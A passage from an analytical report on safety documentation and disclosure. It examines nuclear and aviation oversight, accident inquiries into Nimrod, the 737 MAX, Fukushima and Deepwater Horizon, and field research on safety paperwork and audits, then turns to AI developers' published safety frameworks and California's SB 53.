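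Researchers cannot separate the effects of these changes because every plant had public ratings, peer reviews and federal inspectors, leaving no comparable plants that lacked one of them. The NRC's figures also start in 1985, several years after INPO was founded. Hausman's study of electricity markets found that deregulation later gave some owners a stronger financial reason to avoid shutdowns.

In aviation, too, it is hard to separate the effect of audits from other causes. ICAO began its audits in 1999, after a rise in accidents. It shows that fatal accidents then became much rarer, but it credits growing concern about safety, better technology and other oversight measures as well as the audits. According to a Flight Safety Foundation summary of an ICAO document, countries' audit scores correlate with their accident rates. But rich countries can afford both better regulators and newer aircraft,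 so the correlation does not show that raising a score prevents accidents, and it is even weaker evidence that publishing the score does.

### The case against secrecy

Officials have several reasons for keeping safety information confidential, and each applies only to certain kinds of information. According to the FAA's study, American bank regulators keep their ratings of banks secret because a bad rating could make depositors withdraw their money all at once. But the same regulators must publish their enforcement orders. Another concern in the study was that if the FAA reduced an airline's safety to one number, people would use it to rank airlines even if it could not predict accidents. That concern is a reason for caution, but also for publishing better information and explaining its limits.

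The argument that confidentiality encourages candour is strongest where people volunteer what nobody else knows, as pilots do when they report to NASA, and much weaker for documents that a company has to file anyway. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC began to withhold far more of these mandatory filings, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC and Nuclear Power Safety in 2014* (2015) complained. The group, a frequent critic of the agency, found that the NRC had withheld virtually every document it received from plant owners about fire protection and emergency planning, though none of the owners had asked for secrecy. When the agency released the documents after repeated requests, it had removed only personal information, which suggests that they contained little of use to terrorists.

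Some of the hidden documents were requests to change a plant's licence or exempt it from a safety rule. The public has a legal right to review and contest such requests, but could not do so without knowing about them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Safety Improving* (2015) dates the practice of hiding documents to 2004. It also describes two NRC employees who faced repeated investigations after raising concerns about flooding at one plant and earthquakes at another. Confidentiality can protect candour only if staff can speak without fear, and these employees' colleagues may have learned to keep quiet.

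The group also reported that near misses at American plants fell from 19 in 2010 to 11 in 2014, while the NRC was still withholding documents. This is weak evidence that secrecy did no harm, because the figures are small and the withheld documents concerned fires and emergencies, where a weakness might not cause a near miss for decades. Residents could have challenged an exemption request before then if they had been able to read it.

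## What accident inquiries found in the safety documents

After a disaster, investigators can often read safety documents that companies and regulators had kept confidential, and compare them with what went wrong. In each of the four cases below, an organisation had produced the documents its regulator expected, and someone had accepted them.

| Accident | Document | Who wrote it | Who checked it | Public beforehand? |
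|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAF Nimrod, 2006 | Safety case for the aircraft | BAE Systems, then a defence ministry team | QinetiQ, as independent adviser | No |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Safety assessments of flight-control software | Boeing | Mainly Boeing staff acting for the FAA | No |
| Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 | Inspection records and tsunami assessments | TEPCO, the operator | Japan's nuclear regulator | Partly |
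| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Oil-spill response plan | A contractor, for BP | The offshore drilling regulator | Not routinely |

The cases show who already had the documents and what those people missed, but not how often public readers catch errors, because outsiders could read so little of this material.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, traced the danger to design changes made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the inquiry's summary.

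Regulations introduced in 2002 required every military aircraft to have a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry's report, as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work. It left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the fire hazard that later destroyed the aircraft was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not reveal how many hazards remained open. The ministry's project team then rated the fire hazard "tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader later accepted that the team should not have graded an explosion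 there as "improbable".

QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports, and the ministry's team had not read them carefully. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. In November 2004, while work on the safety case continued, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, but even then nobody properly reconsidered the fire hazard.

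A reader without engineering training could have seen that 40% of the hazards were still open. More readers would therefore have made an objection more likely, although the two organisations paid to check the work did not notice. However, the military would have had reasons not to publish a list of an aircraft's weaknesses.

The engineers and crews at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, could have read the safety case without the risk of making it public. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that they had no part in writing it and that very few knew it existed. They worked on an ageing aircraft with a history of fuel leaks, so they were well placed to question the claim that fuel was unlikely to reach a hot pipe. Giving them the document would probably have achieved more than putting it on a public website.

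Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry stop outsourcing safety cases, give front-line staff a major role in writing them and create an independent airworthiness authority. In a December 2009 statement, he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *Nimrod Review*).

### Boeing's assessments of the 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor caused a flight-control program called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had added MCAS because the larger engines changed how the aircraft handled.

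An aircraft manufacturer must assess what would happen if a system such as MCAS failed, and the FAA can delegate approval of the assessment to authorised employees of the manufacturer. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, reports that the FAA at first kept the right to approve two of the main safety analyses relevant to MCAS, but handed both to Boeing in the last few months before it certified the aircraft. It delegated the second just after rejecting the latest version over information that needed correcting.

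Boeing originally designed MCAS to move part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let MCAS act at lower speeds. It did not update some certification documents, including a preliminary safety assessment, to reflect these changes.

Boeing also judged that a false activation was not dangerous enough to require a second sensor. Yet in a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react to such an activation and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in internal documents for years but never told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to. The House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) adds that, according to American accident investigators, Boeing never fully assessed how a false activation would appear to pilots.

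Boeing replied that it had not hidden MCAS and had repeatedly described it to regulators as new. The committee's staff accepted that the FAA knew about MCAS. But they found minutes from 2013 in which Boeing employees agreed to present it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because emphasising that it was new might lead to "greater certification and training impact". In March 2016, hours after approving a more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign.

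Stricter enforcement of the existing rules might not have helped. After the first crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no breach of the rules. In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* (2021), the transport department's inspector general also concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash.

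An accurate public description of MCAS would probably have drawn objections to its reliance on one sensor. A Boeing engineer had asked about that reliance in 2015, and the version of MCAS on Boeing's military tanker used at least two sensors. In data on an FAA website, CNN later found at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment. Outsiders could therefore have learned that the sensors were fragile, but not that MCAS depended on a single one.

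Publishing the documents that Boeing had failed to update would have been less useful and possibly harmful, because readers would have seen a weaker and apparently safer program than the one airlines received. An AI developer could make the same mistake by publishing an assessment of a model and then changing the model without updating the assessment.

The second crash is a partial test of what disclosure can achieve. Boeing sent airlines technical details of MCAS on 10 November 2018, twelve days after the first crash and four months before the second, so the industry knew about the system by then. Those details were much less than a full safety assessment, but the second crash shows that telling people about a hazard does not necessarily enable them to manage it.

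A better incident report might have prevented the first crash. The day before, different pilots had met the same fault on the same aircraft and regained control by cutting power to the part of the tail that MCAS moved. Their captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but left out the tail's unexpected movement and the switches that had stopped it, so the next crew lacked the most useful information.

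The inspector general made 14 recommendations on how the FAA certifies aircraft and oversees Boeing. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about their designs but leaves the assessments confidential.

### False records and ignored warnings at Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and knocked out the power for its cooling systems. Three reactors melted down. The operator, TEPCO, had previously falsified inspection records and underestimated the tsunami risk. Publication would have affected these two failures differently.

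The false records became public in 2002. *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (National Research Council, 2014) reports that TEPCO admitted falsifying reports to the regulator 29 times from 1988 to 1998 and cheating in safety inspections at Fukushima Daiichi in 1993 and 1994. An inspector who had worked at the plant for the American company General Electric had told the government in 2000; the regulator had not discovered the fraud by reading the records. Publishing the records earlier would probably not have exposed it, because readers could not have recognised a false entry without inspecting the reactor.

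Because of the scandal, TEPCO's president resigned and the company had to shut all 17 of its reactors for checks. But the pressure was about the honesty of inspection records, and it did not lead TEPCO to protect the plant against a large tsunami.

TEPCO did its own assessment of the tsunami danger, using a method from a civil engineering society whose expert committee included many people from the power industry. In 2002 it estimated the highest tsunami at the plant at about 5.7 metres. In 2008 its engineers based a calculation on a government panel's published warning about earthquakes off that coast and got 15.7 metres. Managers asked for more research instead of building new defences. TEPCO gave the regulator the higher figure on 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami of roughly that height arrived.

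At least one outside expert spotted the problem in advance. In 2009 the geologist Yukinobu Okamura, who sat on a government panel reviewing TEPCO's earthquake assessment, asked why it ignored a huge tsunami that had struck the region in 869. The regulator left the question for a later stage of the review. Okamura saw this gap without the secret 15.7-metre figure. Publishing that figure would have made his objection harder to postpone, because local residents and politicians could have asked why the company was not acting on its own calculation.

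Blandford and May describe the flood risk at Fukushima as "anticipated and disregarded". They also object to the habit of dismissing such floods as once-in-a-thousand-years events. A plant that operates for 40 years has about a 4% chance of experiencing one, and there are hundreds of reactors in the world. They found that the industry has been readier to adopt lessons that also make plants more efficient than lessons, such as the need for better flood defences, that require spending money now to avoid an uncertain disaster.

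The regulator was poorly placed to insist because it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power and relied on the industry for technical expertise. Yet in a 2004 report under an international safety treaty, the Japanese government said the regulator's work was "substantially separated" from promotion. A country can meet a duty to report on its safety arrangements with a description that is formally correct but misleading.

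The Japanese parliament's inquiry called the Fukushima accident "profoundly manmade" and recommended a more independent regulator. Japan created one in 2012 and barred its senior officials from moving to the ministry that promotes nuclear power. The National Research Council cautioned that the new body was unlikely to be effective unless it also adopted good safety practices.

### Five oil companies with almost the same plan

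BP's oil-spill response plan for the Gulf of Mexico contained some errors that a reader could spot without technical knowledge. It listed walruses among the animals that might need protection, although none live in the Gulf. It also named as an expert a biologist who had died in 2005, about four years before the regulator, the Minerals Management Service, approved the plan.

A less obvious but more important error was that the plan relied on how much oil the equipment could handle in theory, which greatly overstated what crews could collect from oil spread across the open sea. The plan considered a worst case of 250,000 barrels a day and claimed that BP could call on enough equipment to recover nearly twice that amount. When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, the well leaked at most about 60,000 barrels a day, roughly a quarter of the worst case, and skimming vessels recovered only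 about 3% of the oil.

In June 2010 a congressional subcommittee compared BP's plan with those of ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell. Its chairman, Edward Markey, described the five plans as 90% identical. Three of the other four companies' plans also mentioned walruses, and two gave a phone number for the same dead expert. The companies had used the same contractor to write the plans.

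Some shared text made sense, because the companies drilled in the same waters and would have hired many of the same response vessels. But the mentions of walruses suggest that nobody at four of the companies had read the plan carefully enough to ask whether it described the right sea. The regulator accepted all five plans without asking this either.

Publishing the plan would probably have exposed its silliest mistakes, but only if someone had a reason to read hundreds of pages about a spill that had not happened. Journalists and congressional staff found the references to walruses within weeks of the leak starting. Removing those references would have made the plan less embarrassing, but it would not have helped recover more oil. To challenge the recovery claim, a reader would have needed to know how skimmers perform at sea. The Coast Guard and rival response contractors had that knowledge.

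The presidential commission on the spill recommended in 2011 that the Coast Guard and other expert agencies review these plans too. It also wanted the government to invite public comments before approving a plan and to publish it afterwards. This is better than publication alone because the regulator would receive objections while it could still reject the plan.

The four other companies announced in July 2010 that they would spend $1 billion on equipment to contain a deepwater leak. Their embarrassment in Congress may have contributed, but they had also just seen a competitor face enormous costs for lacking such equipment.

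### What inquiries leave out

Public inquiries are held after accidents, so they don't examine any accidents that safety documents may have prevented. If engineers read a safety case, replaced a dangerous pipe on an aircraft and prevented a fire, people outside the organisation would probably never hear about it. Blandford and May warn that efforts to learn from nuclear accidents tend to concentrate on failures and sometimes neglect what worked.

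Accident inquiries can't show how much bad documents contribute to accidents, because they examine only plants that had one. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 plants have serious errors in their safety documents, but that these errors have no effect on the risk of an accident. If ten plants then have accidents, investigators should expect to find errors at about six of them. Readers of those six reports could easily conclude that the errors contributed to the accidents, even though plants with sound documents had accidents at the same rate.

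Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The National Research Council notes that an American nuclear plant can log more than 100 problems a day, most of them minor. The congressional staff who investigated the 737 MAX received about 600,000 pages of records. An engineer's short question about a sensor stands out among them mainly because the sensor later failed.

Inquiries can also have political aims. Republicans on the House committee did not endorse the 737 MAX report, and their senior member, Sam Graves, complained that the investigation began with its conclusion and "worked backwards from there", according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. Graves's complaint is a reason to be careful with the report's judgements about motives, but a weaker reason to doubt its account of the certification process, because the inspector general separately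 found that the FAA had misunderstood MCAS.

The inquiries are more reliable on the narrower question of how the people who were supposed to catch an error missed it. For example, the Nimrod inquiry found evidence that QinetiQ signed off reports it had not read, and that evidence does not depend on hindsight or on how many other safety cases were sound.

### The argument over safety cases

Haddon-Cave thought military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long, obscure documents and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors then checked the process rather than the substance.

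Lord Cullen had heard very similar complaints at the inquiry into a fatal train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999. One witness told him that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Cullen began to publish his findings in 2001, the year BAE started work on the Nimrod's safety case, but they did not stop the aviation industry from repeating the rail industry's failure.

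Yet Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, and in 2017 called them "invaluable" when used properly. Writing one can force engineers to state why they believe a system is safe and to notice where evidence is missing. The Nimrod case partly supports this view, because BAE's analysis did list the fatal hazard, and the inquiry concluded that proper care in the rest of the work would have saved the aircraft.

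The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has raised the more basic objection that people asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, consider this risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism, although they work in the research community that developed many of the methods. They reject some others, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only after finishing the design.

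Several proposed reforms address this bias. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would not begin by assuming safety. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of York University advised authors to argue that "the risks are controlled", not that the system is safe, and to state where more work is needed. Kelly also wanted someone with the right skills to challenge each case, and warned that complicated diagrams can make a weak argument look strong. Challengers would help only if they had the time and authority to delay approval, and QinetiQ's representatives never tried to delay it.

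Haddon-Cave also wanted these documents to be much shorter, written in plain language and easily accessible to the staff who operate and maintain the aircraft. A short document is easier for a mechanic or a minister to read, but it may leave out details that an outside expert needs to test the argument. Cullen proposed a short main document that would state the methods used and where readers could find the details.

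There is little evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues found almost no research on whether the money spent on them would prevent more harm if spent on other safety work, such as following detailed technical standards. The main review of their effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. Researchers also have few safety cases to study, because organisations rarely publish them. Publishing more could be useful even if it did not improve the individual systems, because researchers could compare many safety cases and learn which kinds of argument tend to fail.

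Habli and colleagues propose that researchers observe how engineers use safety cases, then test competing explanations of their effects, including unfavourable ones. They think it very unlikely that safety cases have no effect, because safety cases at least use money that could have paid for other safety work.

British regulators have kept safety cases and added warnings about how they go wrong. The MAA's *MASSC*, the military's guidance, has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod inquiry and Kelly's work, though it still uses the name "safety case". The Office for Nuclear Regulation also included lessons from Nimrod in its guide for inspectors. Better guidance may improve the documents, but the Nimrod team did not follow the safety management plan it already had.

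## Field studies of safety paperwork

Field researchers study how safety documents are used on ordinary days, whereas accident inquiries examine them after something has gone badly wrong. The researchers watch people work, interview them, and read their employers' plans and audits, so they can follow how box-ticking develops inside an organisation, often without anyone intending it. Much of this research comes from a small group of safety scientists in Australia, including Andrew Rae, David Provan, Sidney Dekker and Ben Hutchinson.

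### Safety work and the safety of work

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguished the prevention of injury, which they called the safety of work, from safety work. Safety work is whatever an organisation does mainly to manage safety, such as training sessions, risk assessments, audits and plans. Filling in a risk assessment for a saw, for example, protects a worker's hand only if it leads someone to fit a guard or use the saw differently.

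Their model divides safety work into four kinds. Physical safety work changes equipment or the workplace, and administrative safety work produces rules and procedures. Social safety work, such as opening a meeting with a story about an accident, expresses a shared commitment to safety. Demonstrated safety work convinces outsiders, such as clients and regulators, that the organisation is safe. A published safety plan is demonstrated safety work almost by definition, though it may be administrative too.

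Rae and Provan argued that safety work is primarily a performance, though not a dishonest one, and that preventing injuries is only part of its purpose. A building contractor that cannot convince clients it is safe gets no contracts, so it has good reason to spend time convincing them. Their argument is a model and does not measure how much safety work fails to prevent injuries.

*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) describes what safety staff do all day. The staff spent most of their effort on administrative, demonstrated and social work, and found it hard to get physical changes made. Line managers' objectives took priority over their advice, and the safety staff often could not explain what a task was meant to achieve. This is a reason to doubt that a new safety office will gradually get a company to follow its own procedures. If its staff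 have no authority over the work, the office may mostly produce more procedures.

### From a legal duty to a better document

International rules require shipping companies to run a safety management system that suits their own ships and that an auditor can check. A visiting auditor can assess a standard system more easily than one closely fitted to a single ship, so many companies buy a generic system that is sure to pass. An officer on a Norwegian vessel carrying fish feed told interviewers that owners just bought the product and did not adapt it to the ship's work.

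Next, a consultant or safety officer fills in the template. Companies hire these specialists because they know what auditors expect, while the crew are busy and may know little about the regulations. The specialists have a reason to include too much. A fish-farm manager explained that his company needed a procedure for every task because someone would be blamed if a task without one went wrong. Risk&Regulation's *Artefacts of risk management* raises the same concern about risk registers, the lists in which organisations record their risks. Staff may become so focused on showing they are accountable that they pay less attention to the risks themselves.

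Auditors check that the safety plan exists. In a short visit, it is much easier to confirm that a plan has the right headings and signatures than to watch a dangerous job that happens twice a year. Staff learn what to show auditors. A Norwegian cargo-ship captain said of reports and audits, "We answer what we know our parents want to hear."

When an auditor finds a fault, the usual remedy is a better document. In *Audit masquerade* (2024), Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae analysed 327 corrective actions that audits had ordered and found only a weak connection with physical safety. Suppose an auditor finds no signed risk assessment for lifting loads with a crane. The company writes one, and the auditor closes the matter at the next visit after seeing the signature, without anyone having to look at the crane. Hutchinson was asked on the podcast *The Safety of Work* whether audits improve the safety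 of work, and he answered, "Possibly, but it depends."

However, the audit results do not measure all of a company's safety effort. A good company may repair dangerous equipment as soon as a mechanic reports it, so auditors find mostly paperwork problems. A revised procedure can also change how people work later. The 327 actions are strong evidence of what auditors ask for, but weaker evidence of how dangerous the audited sites were.

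Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, approached the question from the other end. They read 44 major accident reports for statements about what a better audit could have done, and found nine kinds of failure in four groups:

- **Understanding:** Auditors misjudged how serious a threat was.
- **Timing:** Known problems got worse, and the audits did not prompt anyone to act soon enough.
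- **Purpose:** People were confused about what the audit was for and what it covered.
- **Focus:** Auditors concentrated on paperwork and missed critical hazards, sometimes while praising the site's performance.

A favourable audit that misses a serious hazard can be worse than no audit, because managers may stop looking for the hazard. But these findings come from accident inquiries, so hindsight and selection bias limit them.

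### Why the paperwork accumulates

Rae and co-authors introduced the term "safety clutter" in 2018 for procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but do not make operational work safer. They described three ways it builds up: two departments ask separately for the same information, a rule that made sense for one dangerous task spreads to tasks without the danger, or a procedure becomes so detailed that it covers steps any competent worker would get right.

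Requirements are easier to add than to remove. Managers can show they have responded to an accident by adding a form, but they may be blamed for the next accident if they remove one, even if the form would not have prevented it. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) summarises research which found that companies often responded to serious incidents with blanket requirements that went far beyond the original problem. A safety coordinator described one generic policy as "still there, but it does not match what we actually do now".

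Suppose a building site starts with 50 safety requirements, and each year it adds six and removes one. After ten years it has 100. If supervisors still have an hour a day to check them, the average time for each falls from 72 seconds to 36. The few checks that prevent deaths are now mixed in with twice as many others, and workers who know that most of the forms are useless may sign the important ones just as quickly.

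A position paper from RMIT, an Australian university, cites Dekker's argument that safety has not improved in step with the growth of procedures in many workplaces. This is consistent with the procedures being clutter, but does not prove that they are useless. Accidents might have increased without them, or the remaining hazards might be harder to control. The best way to find out is to remove a suspect requirement at some sites and compare them with the rest, but few managers would volunteer to do this with a requirement that might matter.

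### Plans that allow dangerous work to begin

A useless safety plan wastes time and can also increase danger directly. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, called some documents "enabling devices" because work cannot start without them. For example, a client may refuse to let a contractor onto a roof until the contractor submits a risk assessment. Once the contractor submits one and the client gives permission, both believe somebody has dealt with the risk of falling. If the assessment describes a different roof, the workers may be in more danger than if the client had asked to see the safety ropes.

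Hutchinson and colleagues suggested several reasons why people place too much confidence in safety documents. Writing an assumption down makes it seem more real. Completing the document satisfies the wish to solve a problem without anyone having to solve it. Managers then start tracking the document's deadlines and revisions instead of managing the hazard. The paper is theoretical, so it explains how a plan could make work more dangerous but does not estimate how often that happens.

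Rae and Alexander, in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, examined the related problem of safety activities that reassure people without good reason. One way to detect this problem is to ask beforehand what result would lead managers to stop or change the work. If no result would, they cannot learn from the activity whether the work is safe.

The American sociologist Lee Clarke found the same false confidence on a much larger scale in *Mission Improbable* (1999), which examined plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, evacuating people after a nuclear accident and surviving nuclear war. Clarke called these plans "fantasy documents" because organisations had almost no relevant experience to base them on. The plans served mainly to persuade the public and officials that experts had the danger under control, though many of the planners probably believed what they wrote.

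Planners often made these documents plausible by comparing an unfamiliar disaster with a familiar one. A crew that can clean up a small harbour spill may seem able to handle a huge one at sea with more boats and equipment. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska showed the weakness of that reasoning. The oil companies' plan called for equipment to reach a spill within about five hours, but it took more than twelve, partly because the response barge was out of service.

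Clarke distinguished these plans from plans that organisations can test and base on experience. A fire brigade's plan for a house fire is useful because crews fight many house fires and correct the plan when it fails. Organisations cannot correct a plan for an unprecedented disaster in this way. Exercises can help, but mainly with the parts that people can rehearse. They can show, for example, whether the barge works.

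### Why the same system worked at some mines and not at others

For *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation* (2009), Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair interviewed people at Australian mines to learn why similar mandatory safety management systems worked well at some sites but not at others. At the less successful mines, workers and middle managers complied only superficially, even where senior executives at head office wanted the system to succeed.

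Gunningham and Sinclair attributed much of the difference to trust. At the worse sites, a history of conflict had led workers to suspect that managers would use hazard reports and risk assessments against them, so they withheld information the system needed. Regulators had required the same kind of system everywhere but could not make workers believe it was meant to protect them.

Poor safety may cause mistrust as well as result from it. Miners who have watched managers ignore a dangerous roof have good reason not to fill in another form about it. In either case, a better plan would achieve little until managers acted on what workers told them.

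The fieldwork also suggests that the people who write a plan need to know the work. The generic ship systems failed partly because the people who wrote them had never seen the ships. Similarly, few of the Nimrod's ground staff knew that its safety case existed. Not everyone has to help with the paperwork, however. On some ships the captain handles the procedures and reports so that the crew can concentrate on sailing, and a captain knows the ship well enough to notice a procedure that does not fit.

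The most direct remedy for box-ticking is to check the work itself. Wassenaar (2024), in *Twice as likely to die*, draws on Hutchinson's research to recommend that auditors compare written procedures with what they observe and what workers tell them in interviews. Any difference then needs correcting, and sometimes the procedure is wrong. This takes longer than reading documents and requires auditors who understand the work. Wassenaar notes that New Zealand has few of them. Comcare's *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety* asks Australian inspectors what evidence they have that regulating management systems changes frontline work.

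Senior staff also need a personal reason to find out whether the plan is working. In 2015, after the Pike River mining disaster, New Zealand gave company directors such a reason by requiring them to verify that their companies comply with safety law. Wassenaar argues that audits done to meet this duty may not have made work safer. From 2016 to 2022, New Zealand averaged about 23 work-related deaths a year per million working-age people, compared with 11 in Australia and 3 in the United Kingdom.

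These figures do not show that the duty failed. New Zealand based its law on Australia's, which puts a similar duty on directors, so the duty cannot explain why New Zealand's death rate is twice as high. New Zealand's rate fell by about a quarter between 2016 and 2022, but the figures begin after the law took effect, so they do not show whether the trend changed. A volcanic eruption in 2019 killed 22 people, which made that year's rate unusually high.

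Tying consequences to audit scores can make people record results less honestly. At three healthcare organisations, staff extracted the data for ward audits themselves and misrepresented the results, apparently in part because they expected senior nurses to punish bad ones. Penalising a director for ignoring a known hazard, rather than for a poor score, gives the director a reason to find out what workers know rather than to improve the score.

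### What paperwork does well

People rely on safety paperwork to coordinate, more than its critics sometimes recognise. In 1988, night-shift workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. They had not seen the permit that recorded the removal. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. Better conversation might have prevented the disaster, but on a large site with changing shifts and many contractors, people cannot tell everyone everything in person.

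Documents also preserve knowledge after the people who learned it have left. A rule can look pointless to a new engineer because the rule has prevented the accidents that would show why it is needed. Recording the reason for each rule would help organisations keep the useful ones and remove those whose reason no longer applies.

Written rules can strengthen workers' position too. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, give one argument for them: rules settle how much risk is acceptable and give people grounds to stop a job. A junior electrician who feels uneasy may find it hard to contradict a supervisor, but can point to a rule that the power must be off. Clinical audits can have a similar effect, because they make it legitimate for staff to comment on a colleague's work regardless of rank.

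Paperwork is also necessary for enforcement. An inspector can compare a signed maintenance record with the condition of the machine, and a false signature is evidence in court. Without a duty to keep records, a company could claim after an accident that it had done the maintenance and forgotten the date. Even a plan that workers ignore gives a regulator something specific to enforce, but only if the regulator also checks the work.

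### What publication may add

Most of these studies concern documents that companies wrote for clients, auditors and regulators, so they are only indirect evidence about published safety plans. Clarke's work is the main exception, because public officials and residents were an important audience for the plans he examined.

| Work | Evidence | Main readers of the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Provan and colleagues | Observation of safety staff | Managers and other staff |
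| *Audit masquerade* | 327 corrective actions | Managers and auditors |
| Hutchinson and colleagues | 44 major accident reports | Managers and auditors |
| Gunningham and Sinclair | Interviews at mines | Managers, workers and inspectors |
| Clarke | Case studies of disaster plans | Officials and the public |

Publishing safety plans could make box-ticking worse. Once outsiders can quote a plan in court, lawyers have a reason to remove exact numbers, deadlines and admissions of doubt. Engineers need those details, so the company may keep a separate internal document and publish a vaguer one that is accurate but of little use to anyone doing the work. Staff may also take longer to correct mistakes in the plan if every change needs legal review and a public explanation.

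Disclosure could also correct some of the failures that fieldworkers found. Employees who have never seen an internal plan can read a public one and compare it with their work. Outsiders can notice that several companies have published nearly the same text, as congressional staff did with the five oil-spill plans. They can also contest a plan before anyone has to rely on it. One of Clarke's cases was the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, where the county government concluded that a safe evacuation was impossible and refused to help plan one. The company wrote its own plan, in which its employees would direct the evacuation. The federal regulator licensed the plant in 1989, but by then opposition had led the company to agree to close it.

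Opponents of the Shoreham nuclear plant could challenge its evacuation plan without proving that the company was lying, because they knew the local roads and the county could refuse to cooperate. Readers of an AI developer's safety plan rarely have either advantage, since the work takes place on the company's own computers and the plan does not depend on the readers' help.

### What a few chosen sites can show

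A close study of one site can show that a plan had no effect there and why, but not how common such plans are. If researchers picked eight sites at random and found box-ticking at all of them, they could be 95% confident that it occurred at more than about 69% of sites. The calculation fails if they chose sites with known problems, or if only companies unhappy with their paperwork let them in. Selection can also bias the result the other way, because a company with something to hide will probably refuse access.

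Many of the findings also come from researchers who work together and share a theory. Someone who expects safety work to be a performance may interpret an ambiguous meeting that way. The Norwegian interviews ease this concern, because different researchers found similar behaviour in another country and industry. In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, Rae, Provan, Aboelssaad and colleagues (2020) call for safety science to base its claims more firmly on how people actually work, a fair standard for their own claims too.

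The fieldwork shows in detail how a plan can satisfy everyone who checks it and still leave the work unchanged, but it is weaker evidence about the average effect of requiring plans. It is therefore consistent with Bennear's finding that American factories reduced toxic releases more in states that required them to write plans. If factories were all the same size, and such a law cut releases by 30% at a third of them and had no effect at the rest, the average reduction would be 10%. A statistician would be right to report that the law worked, even though a fieldworker who visited a few factories could easily find only plans that nobody used.

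## What AI developers' published safety frameworks say and how they change

Anyone can read an AI developer's published safety framework, but outsiders mostly can't watch the work it describes, as fieldworkers could at mines and on ships. Researchers who study the frameworks can therefore learn what developers promise, how the promises change and whether developers announce the changes, but they learn much less about whether developers keep the promises.

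In a typical framework, the developer names capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone produce a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It commits to testing whether its models have crossed these thresholds and says what it will do if one has. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve developers had published at least one version by February 2025, according to the documents collected in Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026). California's SB 53 took effect almost a year later, so developers did not write those versions to comply with it.

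### What California requires

SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics that their frameworks must cover, including capability thresholds, outside assessments, cybersecurity and the company's own use of its models. It does not specify which tests a developer must run or how much risk is acceptable. A developer only has to explain, in the words of the California State Assembly committee's analysis, "whether and how" it manages catastrophic risks.

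Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If a developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material modification" or require a list of what changed.

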